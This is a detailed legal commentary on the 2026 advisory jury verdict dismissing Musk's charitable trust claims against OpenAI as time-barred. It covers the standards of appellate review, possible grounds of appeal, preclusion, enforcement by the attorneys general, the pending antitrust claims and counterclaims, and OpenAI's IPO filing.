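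The other defence was unclean hands, for which OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival. Musk had asked the judge to keep xAI's business practices out of the trial as irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial, but she ruled that his involvement in the company was "highly relevant" to his credibility and motives. While the jury was out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was building a for-profit in the same field as the one he objected to. The defence requires misconduct connected to the claim. Starting an ordinary company is not misconduct, even if it makes Musk look inconsistent, so the recruiting would have been OpenAI's better argument.

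Outside the courthouse, Savitt told reporters that the jury's decision was "substantive" and meant that Musk had been sitting on his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. The jurors may have thought so, but they made no such finding. The statute of limitations bars a late claim whether the plaintiff delayed carelessly or on purpose. Musk's motives would have mattered more for the defenses of laches and unclean hands.

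### The interrupted hearing

The jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May. Gonzalez Rogers started the remedies phase without them the same morning, according to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026). Starting before the verdict risked wasting everyone's time, but the lawyers and experts were available, and because the jury was only advisory, the judge might have needed the evidence whatever the jurors decided.

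Musk's first witness was C. Paul Wazzan, the damages expert who had calculated the $134 billion. Wazzan attributed between 50 and 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, based partly on Musk's share of the funding before Musk left in 2018. He must have applied the percentage to only part of the business, since half of the company's $852 billion valuation would have been $426 billion. The range is still striking, because Musk supplied less than a third of the donations OpenAI reported between 2016 and 2020.

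The defendants had tried to exclude most of Wazzan's opinions before trial. They objected to the percentage and said he had counted Microsoft's stake in OpenAI twice. Gonzalez Rogers let him testify, explaining that she had to decide whether his method was reliable, not whether she agreed with him. He had been on the stand for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to tell her that the jury had reached a verdict after less than two hours of deliberation.

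## Accepting the verdict and reviewing it on appeal

The jury's verdict had no legal force until Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, which she did in the same court session. According to Gold and Delouya in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, she confirmed an earlier indication that the court would "accept the jury's findings as its own". She then dismissed the claims aloud, and Musk announced the same day that he would appeal. An appeals court would review her decision, not the jury's.

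### What the judge said from the bench

The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", so she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot". *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that she also defended having held the trial, calling the dispute "an important issue to be tried".

The remark about evidence would remind a lawyer of "substantial evidence," a standard that appeals courts use to review binding jury verdicts and the decisions of government agencies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upholds a binding verdict if the evidence was enough for a reasonable jury to reach it, even if a reasonable jury could also have reached the opposite verdict. A judge can apply that standard without deciding which side she believes.

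Gonzalez Rogers had to weigh the evidence herself and decide whether Musk had sued too late. If she asked only whether reasonable jurors could have found that he had, she treated an advisory jury as a binding one. Her words don't really suggest that mistake, because "a substantial amount of evidence" is also an ordinary way of saying "a lot of evidence", and she had just described the findings as the court's own.

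Another of her remarks is harder to explain. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public. Taken literally, this means she committed herself to the jurors' answer before she knew it. She probably meant that she expected to follow them unless the evidence couldn't support their conclusion. But Musk's lawyers could quote the remark to argue that nobody with the legal power to find the facts had weighed them.

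Musk's own complaint was nearly the opposite. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf", which accuses her of making the decision herself and using the jurors to conceal it. But the rules required her to make the decision herself, so his lawyers would do better to argue that she adopted the jury's verdict without reaching her own.

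### The findings she had to make

Rule 39(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge use an advisory jury when the parties have no right to a jury. Rule 52(a) then requires her, like a judge who tried the case alone, to "find the facts specially" and state her conclusions of law separately, either aloud in court or in a written decision.

Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to an advisory jury, Berg reported. Rule 39(c) would also have let the judge, with their consent, use a jury whose verdict counted as if they had a right to a jury trial.

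The jurors gave the judge very little to adopt, since they only ticked "YES" twice. To make full findings on the charitable trust claim, she would have to state when the alleged breach took place, what Musk had read or heard by 5 August 2021, why that would have made a reasonable donor investigate, and why Altman's reassurances did not excuse him from investigating.

They would also show whether Musk actually knew of his claim or only should have known. The verdict did not specify which, although Swift and Miller (2026) reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jury found he knew.

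The judge had no jury finding to adopt on the claim against Microsoft. She could dismiss that claim without one because the trust claim had failed, but as a precaution she could also find that Musk should have suspected Microsoft's role before 14 November 2021. That finding would protect the dismissal if an appeals court decided that the lateness of the claim against OpenAI did not automatically defeat the claim against Microsoft.

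A judge may adopt findings that somebody else wrote. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge ruled for a woman who lost a city job to a man, and took much of his reasoning from a draft by her lawyer. The US Supreme Court criticized the practice but held that the findings were still the judge's own and deserved the usual deference. This precedent gives OpenAI only limited help, because the verdict was two ticks on a form, without the detailed facts that an appeals court could check in the *Anderson* draft.

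Gonzalez Rogers told the parties she would issue a brief written ruling on the dismissal, according to Law360. Later press coverage does not make clear whether she has issued it, what it says, or whether she has entered a final judgment on these claims.

A brief ruling could be enough. In *Vance v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1986), the Ninth Circuit said it need not reverse over missing findings if it can fully understand the issues without them. A few paragraphs on the 2018 term sheet, the 2019 emails, the Twitter post and the end of the rent payments would probably meet that test, particularly if the judge explained why she did not believe Musk's claim that he had been reassured.

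The judge could also go further than the jury and decide the merits as a fallback. An advisory jury doesn't bind her, whether or not it answers a question, and she had heard the evidence on liability. If the Ninth Circuit later disagreed about the deadline, it could then consider the rest of the case immediately. But deciding the merits would take a long opinion, and she promised a brief one.

### How the Ninth Circuit would review the decision

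On appeal, three judges read the transcript and exhibits and hear the lawyers argue, but they don't hear witnesses. How closely they examine a ruling depends on whether it concerns fact or law.

Appeals courts review findings of fact for clear error. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1948) that a finding is clearly erroneous when the reviewing court is left with "the definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". Thinking that the trial judge was probably wrong is not enough. In *Parts and Electric Motors v. Sterling Electric* (1988), a federal appeals court wrote that the decision has to be wrong "with the force of a five-week-old, unrefrigerated dead fish".

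Under *Anderson*, a judge's choice between two permissible views of the evidence cannot be clearly erroneous. The appeals court cannot overturn that choice even if its own judges would have chosen differently.

*Anderson* and Rule 52 both extend the clear-error standard to findings based on documents, so it applies here even though much of the evidence on timing was in writing and appeals judges can read Altman's emails as well as Gonzalez Rogers can. Unlike the appeals judges, she also watched Musk answer the documents by testifying that he had believed Altman.

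It is less obvious that the clear-error standard should cover what Musk should have known, because that question involves a judgment about how a reasonable donor behaves as well as facts about Musk. The Ninth Circuit treats the question as mostly factual. In *Bibeau v. Pacific Northwest Research Foundation* (1999), a former prisoner's suit over radiation experiments, it said it reviews for clear error when the start of the limitations period depends on what a reasonable person should have known.

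Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal might be difficult because whether the deadline had passed was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, citing Reuters).

In January Musk needed only to show that the evidence on timing was disputed, and he succeeded. On appeal, that same dispute protects the judge's decision. Some commentary has missed this change. Subburam takes the January result as a sign that the issue was not straightforward and might still go Musk's way. Subburam also used an AI system to draft a brief for each side on the deadline, and thought that both "read strong". If that's a fair measure of the evidence, Musk should lose on the facts, since two strong cases would be two permissible views under *Anderson*.

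The Ninth Circuit decides questions of law without deferring to the trial judge. These include which limitations period applies and what rule determines when a claim accrues. The Supreme Court also said in *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982) that the clear-error standard does not bind an appeals court if the trial judge based factual findings on a mistaken view of the law.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World rates the chance of reversal as "slim to none". That seems about right for an appeal on the facts alone, but it is too dismissive of the legal questions, at least one of which is serious.

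The jury's unanimity counts for little on appeal. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, though a jury can make a trial's outcome look more legitimate. An appeals judge may still be impressed that nine people agreed within two hours, but has to rule on Gonzalez Rogers's findings.

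OpenAI would have been somewhat safer on appeal with a binding jury verdict. A jury gives no reasons for such a verdict, so an appeals court can only ask whether the evidence could support it. Gonzalez Rogers has to give reasons, and Musk's lawyers can look for mistakes in them.

### Possible grounds of appeal

Musk's lawyers had not set out any legal arguments for an appeal when International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* covered his announcement in May. The article predicted that they would challenge both the finding on timing and the dismissal. Their arguments before Gonzalez Rogers are the best guide to what they might argue, because appeals courts seldom consider points that a party did not raise in the trial court.

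| Possible ground | What Musk did in the trial court | How the Ninth Circuit would review it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge got the facts about his knowledge wrong | Raised it: he testified that he discovered the breach only in late 2022 | Clear error |
| The 2023 deal should have had its own deadline | Raised it: he proposed a similar theory, which she rejected | Afresh |
| She applied the wrong limitations period | Argued the trust claim at trial on the basis of three years | Afresh, if at all |
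| Her instruction misstated when the clock starts | No reported objection, apart from the theory she rejected | Afresh |
| Her findings are inadequate | Available in principle, depending on her written ruling | Whether the court can understand the basis of her decision |
| He was denied a binding jury | Agreed to an advisory one | Afresh, but his consent probably settles it |

Musk's testimony gives his lawyers some support on the facts. He described three "phases" of slowly realising that OpenAI was making money from its work, the last beginning around 2022, according to The Ringer. He also told the jury that thinking someone might steal your car "is not the same as someone stealing it", as SFist (2026) reported, and that he would have sued sooner if he had thought the charity was already stolen.

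The car comparison fits Musk's suspicions in 2017, when there was no breach of trust yet to sue over. It fits less well for 2019, when OpenAI moved its staff and technology into the for-profit. The question then was whether Musk should have inquired into the transfer. Gonzalez Rogers could reasonably conclude that he should have, which is enough to uphold the finding under clear-error review.

Musk has a better argument if he accepts the finding about what he should have known by 2021 but says it doesn't bar a claim based on the January 2023 deal. His lawyers had already raised this point with Gonzalez Rogers, who rejected his version of continuous accrual before trial. That was a ruling on the law, so the Ninth Circuit would owe it no deference.

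Trust law gives him some support, because a trustee's duty not to misuse charitable property does not end with the first breach. If a trustee improperly sold one painting in 2019 and another in 2023, it would be odd for a donor who failed to sue over the first sale to have no remedy for the second. An appeals court could address Gonzalez Rogers's worry about endless suits by limiting the theory to separate, dated transactions.

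OpenAI would reply that any breach happened only once, in 2019, when the charity's work was turned over to a for-profit company, and that the later deals were that company raising money in the ordinary way. If OpenAI had also spent Musk's donations years before the 2023 deal, as the defendants argued, he has to identify what charitable property that deal misused. His best answer is probably the technology, since his money helped pay for the early research and the deal widened Microsoft's rights to what OpenAI had built. But he stopped giving in 2020, and by 2023 most of the money behind that technology had come from others.

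California law governs the claims, so the California Supreme Court has final authority on this question. The Ninth Circuit would have to predict how that court would apply *Aryeh* to a charitable trust, or it could ask the court directly, as California's rules allow. The question of when donors can sue over a charity's successive transactions seems important enough to refer.

If Musk won this point, all three claims could be revived, because he sued every defendant within two years of the 2023 deal. They would cover only that deal. He would still have to prove that a charitable trust existed and that the deal breached it, and then overcome the defenses of laches and unclean hands.

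If the Ninth Circuit applied a four-year limit to the trust claim, based on *American Master Lease*, the cut-off would move to 5 August 2020. The finding that Musk should have known by August 2021 would then not be enough to bar the claim, because that finding could rest on his September 2020 post, which came after the new cut-off. The court would probably send the case back for Gonzalez Rogers to decide what Musk should have known by August 2020.

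But Musk argued the case at trial under a three-year limit. The Ninth Circuit sometimes considers a new argument if it is purely legal and the delay in raising it would not harm the other side. OpenAI would argue that it was harmed, because with an earlier cut-off it would have built its case around 2019 and relied less on the tweet. The change also would not directly help the unjust enrichment claim, which has its own two-year limit.

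An error in instructing an advisory jury matters less than one in instructing a binding jury, because the judge can still find the facts under the correct rule. Here, though, the judge's findings are hard to separate from the jury's. If Gonzalez Rogers simply adopted answers that the jurors reached under a faulty instruction, her own findings have the same fault.

Musk has little reason to object to the reported wording of the instruction, since it was if anything more favorable to him than the California cases. He could argue that the jurors should also have been told that a donor may be less vigilant towards a trustee. That would be a respectable argument if his lawyers asked for such an instruction, but there is no report that they did.

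Musk would find it even harder to object to the order of the questions. According to The Ringer, both sides agreed in advance to the verdict form's instructions, which told jurors to decide the deadline question first. Courts rarely let a party complain on appeal about something it accepted at trial. That agreement does not prevent him from challenging the rejection of his theory about separate deadlines.

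If the written ruling only says that the judge adopts the jury's answers, Musk can argue that it does not satisfy Rule 52. This may be his easiest point to win but also his least valuable, because the usual remedy is to send the case back for proper findings. In *Icicle Seafoods v. Worthington* (1986), a dispute over overtime pay for workers on a seafood-processing barge, the Supreme Court held that the Ninth Circuit should have done this instead of finding the missing facts itself. Gonzalez Rogers could then explain the same result more fully without holding another trial.

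The argument would be stronger if combined with the one about the 2023 deal. The jurors never had to decide whether that deal was a new wrong or a continuation of an old one, and the judge did not resolve the question in any reported remarks from the bench. If the Ninth Circuit thought the distinction mattered, it would have no finding to defer to.

A party can give up the right to a binding jury, and Musk seems to have done so twice, by agreeing to an advisory jury and by dropping his fraud claims. His agreement covered the whole liability phase, including the unjust enrichment claim, which his lawyers might say also carried the right to a binding jury.

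The lack of a binding jury also does not seem to have hurt Musk. The jurors ruled against him unanimously. If their verdict had been binding, he would still have lost, and his appeal would now face the "substantial evidence" standard, which is more forgiving of the verdict.

Musk could also challenge the exclusion of the May 2024 posts by a former OpenAI executive, which his lawyers wanted to use as evidence on timing. Appeals courts give trial judges wide latitude over evidence, and posts from 2024 are weak evidence of what a donor could have found out in 2019. Calling Gonzalez Rogers an activist would not help him much either. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a judge's rulings are almost never enough on their own to show bias.

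### Whether Musk has appealed

On the day of the verdict, Musk wrote on X that he would be "filing an appeal with the Ninth Circuit", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He said he was appealing because the ruling created a precedent for looting charities. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, but a published Ninth Circuit decision would bind every federal trial court in its region. Losing the appeal could therefore bring Musk much closer to creating the precedent he says he fears.

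The losing side starts an appeal by filing a notice, not by announcing that it will appeal. The notice is normally due within 30 days after the court enters final judgment. If Gonzalez Rogers had entered final judgment on 18 May, Musk would have had until 17 June to file, unless he first asked her to reconsider or amend her findings, which can extend the deadline.

The dismissal was probably not final in that sense, because the lawsuit also contains antitrust claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition. The judge had put those claims on hold when she scheduled the first trial, according to Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*, and they were still unresolved after the verdict. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second trial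 phase. Gonzalez Rogers did not sound encouraging about the second phase, saying that one thing she took from the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

Under Rule 54(b), a ruling on only some of the claims in a case is not final unless the judge expressly finds "no just reason for delay" and enters judgment on those claims separately. Without that step, Musk generally has to wait until the whole case is over to appeal, and the judge can revise her ruling in the meantime. One exception allows earlier appeals of some orders that refuse an injunction, and Musk might try to use it because he had asked the court to dismantle the for-profit.

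The antitrust claims seem to have still been open in the summer. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported on 10 July that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider them. They doubted that the claims would succeed, given the judge's scepticism and Microsoft's defence at trial. If the antitrust phase is still open and the judge has not entered a separate judgment, the 30 days to file an ordinary appeal of the May ruling have not begun.

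As of early December 2026, press coverage does not show whether Musk has filed a notice of appeal. There is no report of a Ninth Circuit decision, which is unsurprising because civil appeals there commonly take more than a year.

Two other appeals are easy to confuse with this one because they also involve Musk and the same appeals court. In July 2026 his company xAI appealed the dismissal of its suit accusing OpenAI of taking its trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The other appeal concerns a jury verdict for investors who said Musk had tried to manipulate Twitter's share price before he bought the company. He gave notice of that appeal by early August, according to *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

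## What the ruling settled and what it left open

A judgment can limit later lawsuits in two ways. Claim preclusion stops a party from suing the same opponent twice over the same claim. Issue preclusion stops a party from reopening a question that a court has already decided against it, even in a suit over a different claim. The California Supreme Court explained the difference in *DKN Holdings v. Faerber* (2015), where a landlord won a judgment against one tenant and then sued two others who had signed the same lease. The court allowed the second suit because claim preclusion protects only the parties to the first suit and those closely tied to them.

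### Whether Musk could sue again

Claim preclusion should keep Musk from bringing his three claims against the same defendants in Gonzalez Rogers's court again. It requires a final judgment, which she may not have entered yet, but until she does, she can decline to rehear the claims.

The ruling's effect in other courts is less certain, because judges disagree about whether losing on a deadline counts as losing on the merits. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) that the rules on finality treat a dismissal for missing a deadline "as a judgment on the merits". California courts generally take the opposite view.

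That disagreement mattered in *Semtek v. Lockheed Martin* (2001). A federal court in California dismissed a business dispute under the state's two-year limit, and the plaintiff refiled it in Maryland, which allowed three years. The Supreme Court held that the dismissal did not automatically block the Maryland suit, and that California's preclusion rules governed the dismissal's effect. *Semtek* was in federal court only because the parties came from different states. Musk's case also included federal claims, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the same approach applies in such a case.

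Musk could in theory sue in a state with a longer limit. Texas, where he lives, allows four years for breach of fiduciary duty. But issue preclusion would probably prevent him from relitigating the finding that he knew or should have known of his claim by 5 August 2021. Even a five-year limit counted from that date ran out in August 2026.

Musk has a slightly better chance with claims based on events after he sued. In *Lucky Brand Dungarees v. Marcel Fashions Group* (2020), the Supreme Court said that claim preclusion generally does not bar claims based on conduct after the first complaint. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, more than a year after Musk filed in federal court. If that was a new breach of trust, a three-year limit would run until October 2028.

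Musk could file a new suit over the restructuring, but it would face most of the objections that defeated this one. OpenAI would answer that Musk had already made the restructuring part of his case by asking the court to undo it, and it could repeat its argument that any breach happened in 2019. Musk would also have to show that his gifts, which ended in 2020, gave him a say in a transaction five years later.

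### Why the trust question binds nobody

Issue preclusion applies only to questions that a court actually decided and needed to decide to reach its judgment. The jury heard three weeks of testimony about a charitable trust, but Gonzalez Rogers could dismiss the claims without finding that a trust existed or that anyone had breached it, so issue preclusion does not apply to those questions. The verdict form instructed the jurors to skip them, although Michigan Public's report that the jury "sidestepped" them suggests that the jurors chose to.

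Therefore, no one can use the verdict in another case to prove that OpenAI kept or broke its promises. If another early donor sued, both sides would have to argue about the trust from the beginning.

The finding that Musk sued too late would not bind that donor either. The Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) that a judgment normally binds only the parties. An aircraft enthusiast had sued the government for the plans of an antique plane and lost, and his friend then sued for the same plans. The Court refused to bind the friend to the first result just because both men wanted the same thing. Each donor's deadline would depend on what that donor knew. Few of them received OpenAI's plans by email from Altman, as Musk did, but most would probably still be too late because OpenAI announced its for-profit publicly in 2019.

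The evidence is also available for anyone to use, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, said in Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* that OpenAI won but leaves "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" in the public record.

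### Musk's "precedent to loot charities"

The ruling set no binding precedent. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a federal trial judge's decision is not binding on other judges, or "even upon the same judge in a different case". A jury's answers on a form carry even less weight, because they contain no reasoning for another court to follow. Musk said after the verdict, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), that the judge had granted "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could hide it for a few years, which is wrong as a description of precedent.

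The discovery rule gives donors more time to sue when a charity hides its wrongdoing well. But Musk lost because the jurors thought he had reason to suspect wrongdoing by August 2021.

Other judges might find some of Gonzalez Rogers's legal reasoning persuasive, but much of it favours donors. Her January rulings on specific purposes and donor-advised funds, for example, would do little to help a charity that wanted to ignore its donors' wishes. The main exception is her rejection of Musk's theory of separate deadlines.

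An appeal could change the ruling's effect, depending on what the Ninth Circuit decides and whether it publishes its opinion. The court resolves most appeals in unpublished decisions, which do not bind later panels. If a short unpublished decision upheld the finding about what Musk should have known, the case would have almost no effect on other charities.

A published opinion rejecting separate deadlines for separate transactions would matter much more. A charity could make a modest, visible change that donors tolerated, wait three years, and then make a much larger change of the same kind. If a court treated both as one continuing breach, donors who had not challenged the first change could not challenge the second. This comes closest to the danger Musk describes, although his concern is donors who knew too little, and these donors would be barred because they knew about the first change.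 If the Ninth Circuit ruled for Musk on this point, donors could challenge each major transaction within three years of learning about it.

Either opinion would last only until the California Supreme Court decided the question differently.

### Whether the verdict was a "technicality"

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner, and his lawyer Molo called the deadline a "technical" defence. OpenAI's lawyer Savitt told reporters, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one," as the Daily Journal reported.

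California case law supports Molo's choice of word. In *Lackner v. LaCroix* (1979), a doctor defeated a patient's malpractice suit because it was filed too late, then sued for malicious prosecution, which means bringing a baseless case out of malice. The California Supreme Court ruled against the doctor because a win on the statute of limitations is "technical or procedural" and does not show that the original claim lacked merit. Under the same rule, OpenAI could not rely on this verdict alone to sue Musk for malicious prosecution.

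Savitt is right that this was more than a technicality, which usually suggests a paperwork error such as a missing signature or a filing that arrived a day late. The jurors had to consider what Musk had received, what he had understood and what a reasonable donor would have done about it, and they heard from him in person on all of it.

Savitt's statements went well beyond the jury's finding. He said Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor, but nobody had asked the jurors why Musk delayed. He told the Daily Journal that the jurors had found Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts". They could have believed everything Musk said about his state of mind and still decided that he should have asked more questions in 2019. Savitt also called OpenAI a "mission-driven organization". That may be true, but it was his clients' position at trial, and the jury did not rule on it.

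Musk also overreached when he wrote, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" in a statement that Law360 also quoted. There were at least two other questions, whether his gifts had created a trust and whether OpenAI's leaders had breached it, and the judge had called the first a toss-up. Molo was more careful, saying only that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and that he thought the evidence of a breach was strong.

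### Who else can enforce a charity's purposes

California lets several parties besides donors hold a charity to its purpose, which makes Musk's complaint about looting much less serious than it would be if only donors could. Under Section 5142 of the state's Corporations Code, a nonprofit, its officers, its directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general can all sue over a breach of charitable trust. California wrote that section for its own nonprofits, and OpenAI's is a Delaware corporation, but the list is a fair guide to whom the state trusts with enforcement.

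In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed a minority of a college's trustees to sue over a plan to turn the college into a conventional medical school. The court reasoned that the attorney general might not learn of every abuse or have the resources to pursue it. A similar suit by directors of OpenAI's nonprofit seems unlikely because most of them would be suing over a structure they help run. According to Local News Matters, all but one also sat on the for-profit's board at the time of the verdict.

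That leaves the attorneys general. States let them sue on behalf of the public, which benefits from charitable gifts but cannot easily sue for itself. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years from the date a claim to enforce a charitable trust accrues. The table compares that with Musk's three years, assuming that each event was a breach and that the limitations period began on the day it happened.

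| Event | Three-year deadline for a donor | California attorney general's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI LP launches, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
| Microsoft's first investment, July 2019 | July 2022 | July 2029 |
| Microsoft's second investment, March 2021 | March 2024 | March 2031 |
| Microsoft's third investment, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2033 |
| Restructuring, October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

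California could therefore still sue over the 2019 launch, which was probably the main reason Musk's claims were late. An order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) lists the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, among the parties to Musk's suit, but the verdict would not prevent the state from suing, because the only finding in the case concerned what Musk should have known.

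Musk and Zilis had applied for relator status, which lets a private person sue in the attorney general's name and under his supervision. Bonta's office refused in a decision served on 14 April 2025. OpenAI's lawyers filed that decision with the court the next day as the *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

The refusal may have denied Musk a longer time limit as well as official support. Section 12596 sets a ten-year limit for actions "brought by the Attorney General", and a relator could argue that his suit is one of those. Under that limit, even a claim over the founders' talks in 2017 would have been in time in August 2024. Courts might not have accepted the argument for a suit that Musk had already begun on his own behalf. Still, relator status was probably his only way to avoid the three-year limit on his trust claim altogether.

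The refusal did not establish that OpenAI had behaved properly. An attorney general can turn down a relator because he distrusts the applicant's motives, prefers to negotiate, or wants to keep control of the case. Bonta was already examining OpenAI's plans, as was Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings, who supervises the nonprofit because it is incorporated there.

### The terms the two states set

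In October 2025 both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. Jennings published hers in a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main terms were these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
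- The nonprofit keeps a safety and security committee that can require changes to a model or halt its release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the for-profit's board.
- Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors who do not sit on the for-profit's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Bonta also secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

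These terms give the states a detailed, dated list of written promises, which Musk never had. The states would not have to prove what Altman meant in a 2015 email. The power to halt a model's release is also stronger than anything in OpenAI's founding papers.

The terms' weakness is that they depend on the nonprofit's willingness to use its powers. In May 2026, all but one of the directors who would decide whether to overrule the for-profit also sat on its board. Local News Matters called the prospect of their doing so "only a theoretical possibility". A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board is due by the end of October 2026, but would not change the balance much.

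The terms also do little to enforce the conditions Musk says he attached to his gifts. They do not require OpenAI to open-source its technology, and they accept that a for-profit company does most of the work. The attorneys general chose to keep a charity in control of a business instead of trying to turn the business back into a charity. That was a reasonable way to protect the public's interest, and probably the only practical one by 2025. But it leaves open whether OpenAI was entitled to create the business.

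Bonta could still raise that question in court. But he has agreed to terms for the new structure, so he would find it awkward to challenge the old one, and a judge might ask what was left to fix. He seems much more likely to sue to enforce the 2025 terms than to sue over the events of 2019.

### The rest of the lawsuit

The trial resolved only part of the case. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) counted 26 claims in Musk's original suit. Some were out of the case before trial, including three that Gonzalez Rogers dismissed with prejudice in August 2025, so Musk cannot file them again. Two of those three claims alleged civil racketeering, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

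The May verdict did not dispose of the antitrust claims. They allege, in part, that OpenAI pressed investors not to fund its rivals, including xAI. The finding about August 2021 should not weaken these claims much, because that pressure allegedly came during fundraising in 2024. Winning them would not revive the dispute about the charity. Antitrust law protects competition, so a court could stop OpenAI from restricting its investors without considering what Musk's donations were for.

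OpenAI also has counterclaims against Musk and xAI, which it filed in April 2025. OpenAI accuses Musk of a campaign to damage the company through attacks in the press and on X, harassing lawsuits, a pretextual demand for corporate records and a "sham bid" for its assets. The bid was the $97.4 billion offer of February 2025, which OpenAI says Musk designed to disrupt its fundraising. OpenAI wants an order forbidding further unlawful interference and compensation for the harm already done.

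Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims in August 2025, and they were still pending when the jury returned its verdict. OpenAI described them as compulsory, meaning they arise from the same events as Musk's claims. A party must bring compulsory counterclaims in the existing case or lose them, so OpenAI cannot drop them now and expect to sue over the same conduct later.

The verdict gives OpenAI's counterclaims only limited help because the jury made no finding about Musk's motives. The allegations about harassing lawsuits also face a legal obstacle. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court held that bringing a lawsuit is protected unless the suit is objectively baseless. Courts have since applied that protection more widely, and it is hard to call a case baseless after a judge has sent it to trial. The allegations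 about the bid are more promising for OpenAI because they depend on whether Musk and his investors ever meant to buy anything.

Press reports do not mention a trial date for the antitrust claims or the counterclaims. Molo said after the verdict that he would ask permission to appeal without waiting for them to be resolved.

The Oakland verdict has no direct effect on a separate antitrust suit that SpaceXAI brought in Texas against Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT on the iPhone. SpaceXAI is the name xAI took after SpaceX bought it. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported that Apple had settled while the claims against OpenAI continued.

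### OpenAI's structure and its stock offering

OpenAI's most immediate benefit from winning was keeping its structure and leaders. *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who said that undoing the conversion and returning about $150 billion to the nonprofit would have been "catastrophic" for the company. Gonzalez Rogers might well have ordered a milder remedy even if Musk had won, but a company cannot easily sell shares to the public while a court is considering whether to dismantle it.

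With that risk reduced, OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). OpenAI said it announced the filing because it expected a leak. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* added that the company had not decided when to sell the shares.

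Kat Liu, a vice president at the research firm IPOX, told Reuters that the verdict had "removed a major obstacle to an IPO" and had probably encouraged OpenAI to move faster, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI preparing to file for IPO within days (Report)*. The timing is consistent with her view, but a filing of this size takes months to prepare, so OpenAI must have started before it knew the verdict.

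"Removed" is a little too strong while Musk can still appeal. Investors would also be buying into a company whose directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns on safety questions, and two attorneys general can enforce those terms. Each share sold would make the structure harder to undo. If the Ninth Circuit revived the claim over the 2023 deal after a listing, Gonzalez Rogers would have to weigh any remedy against the interests of public shareholders who bought in after she dismissed the case.
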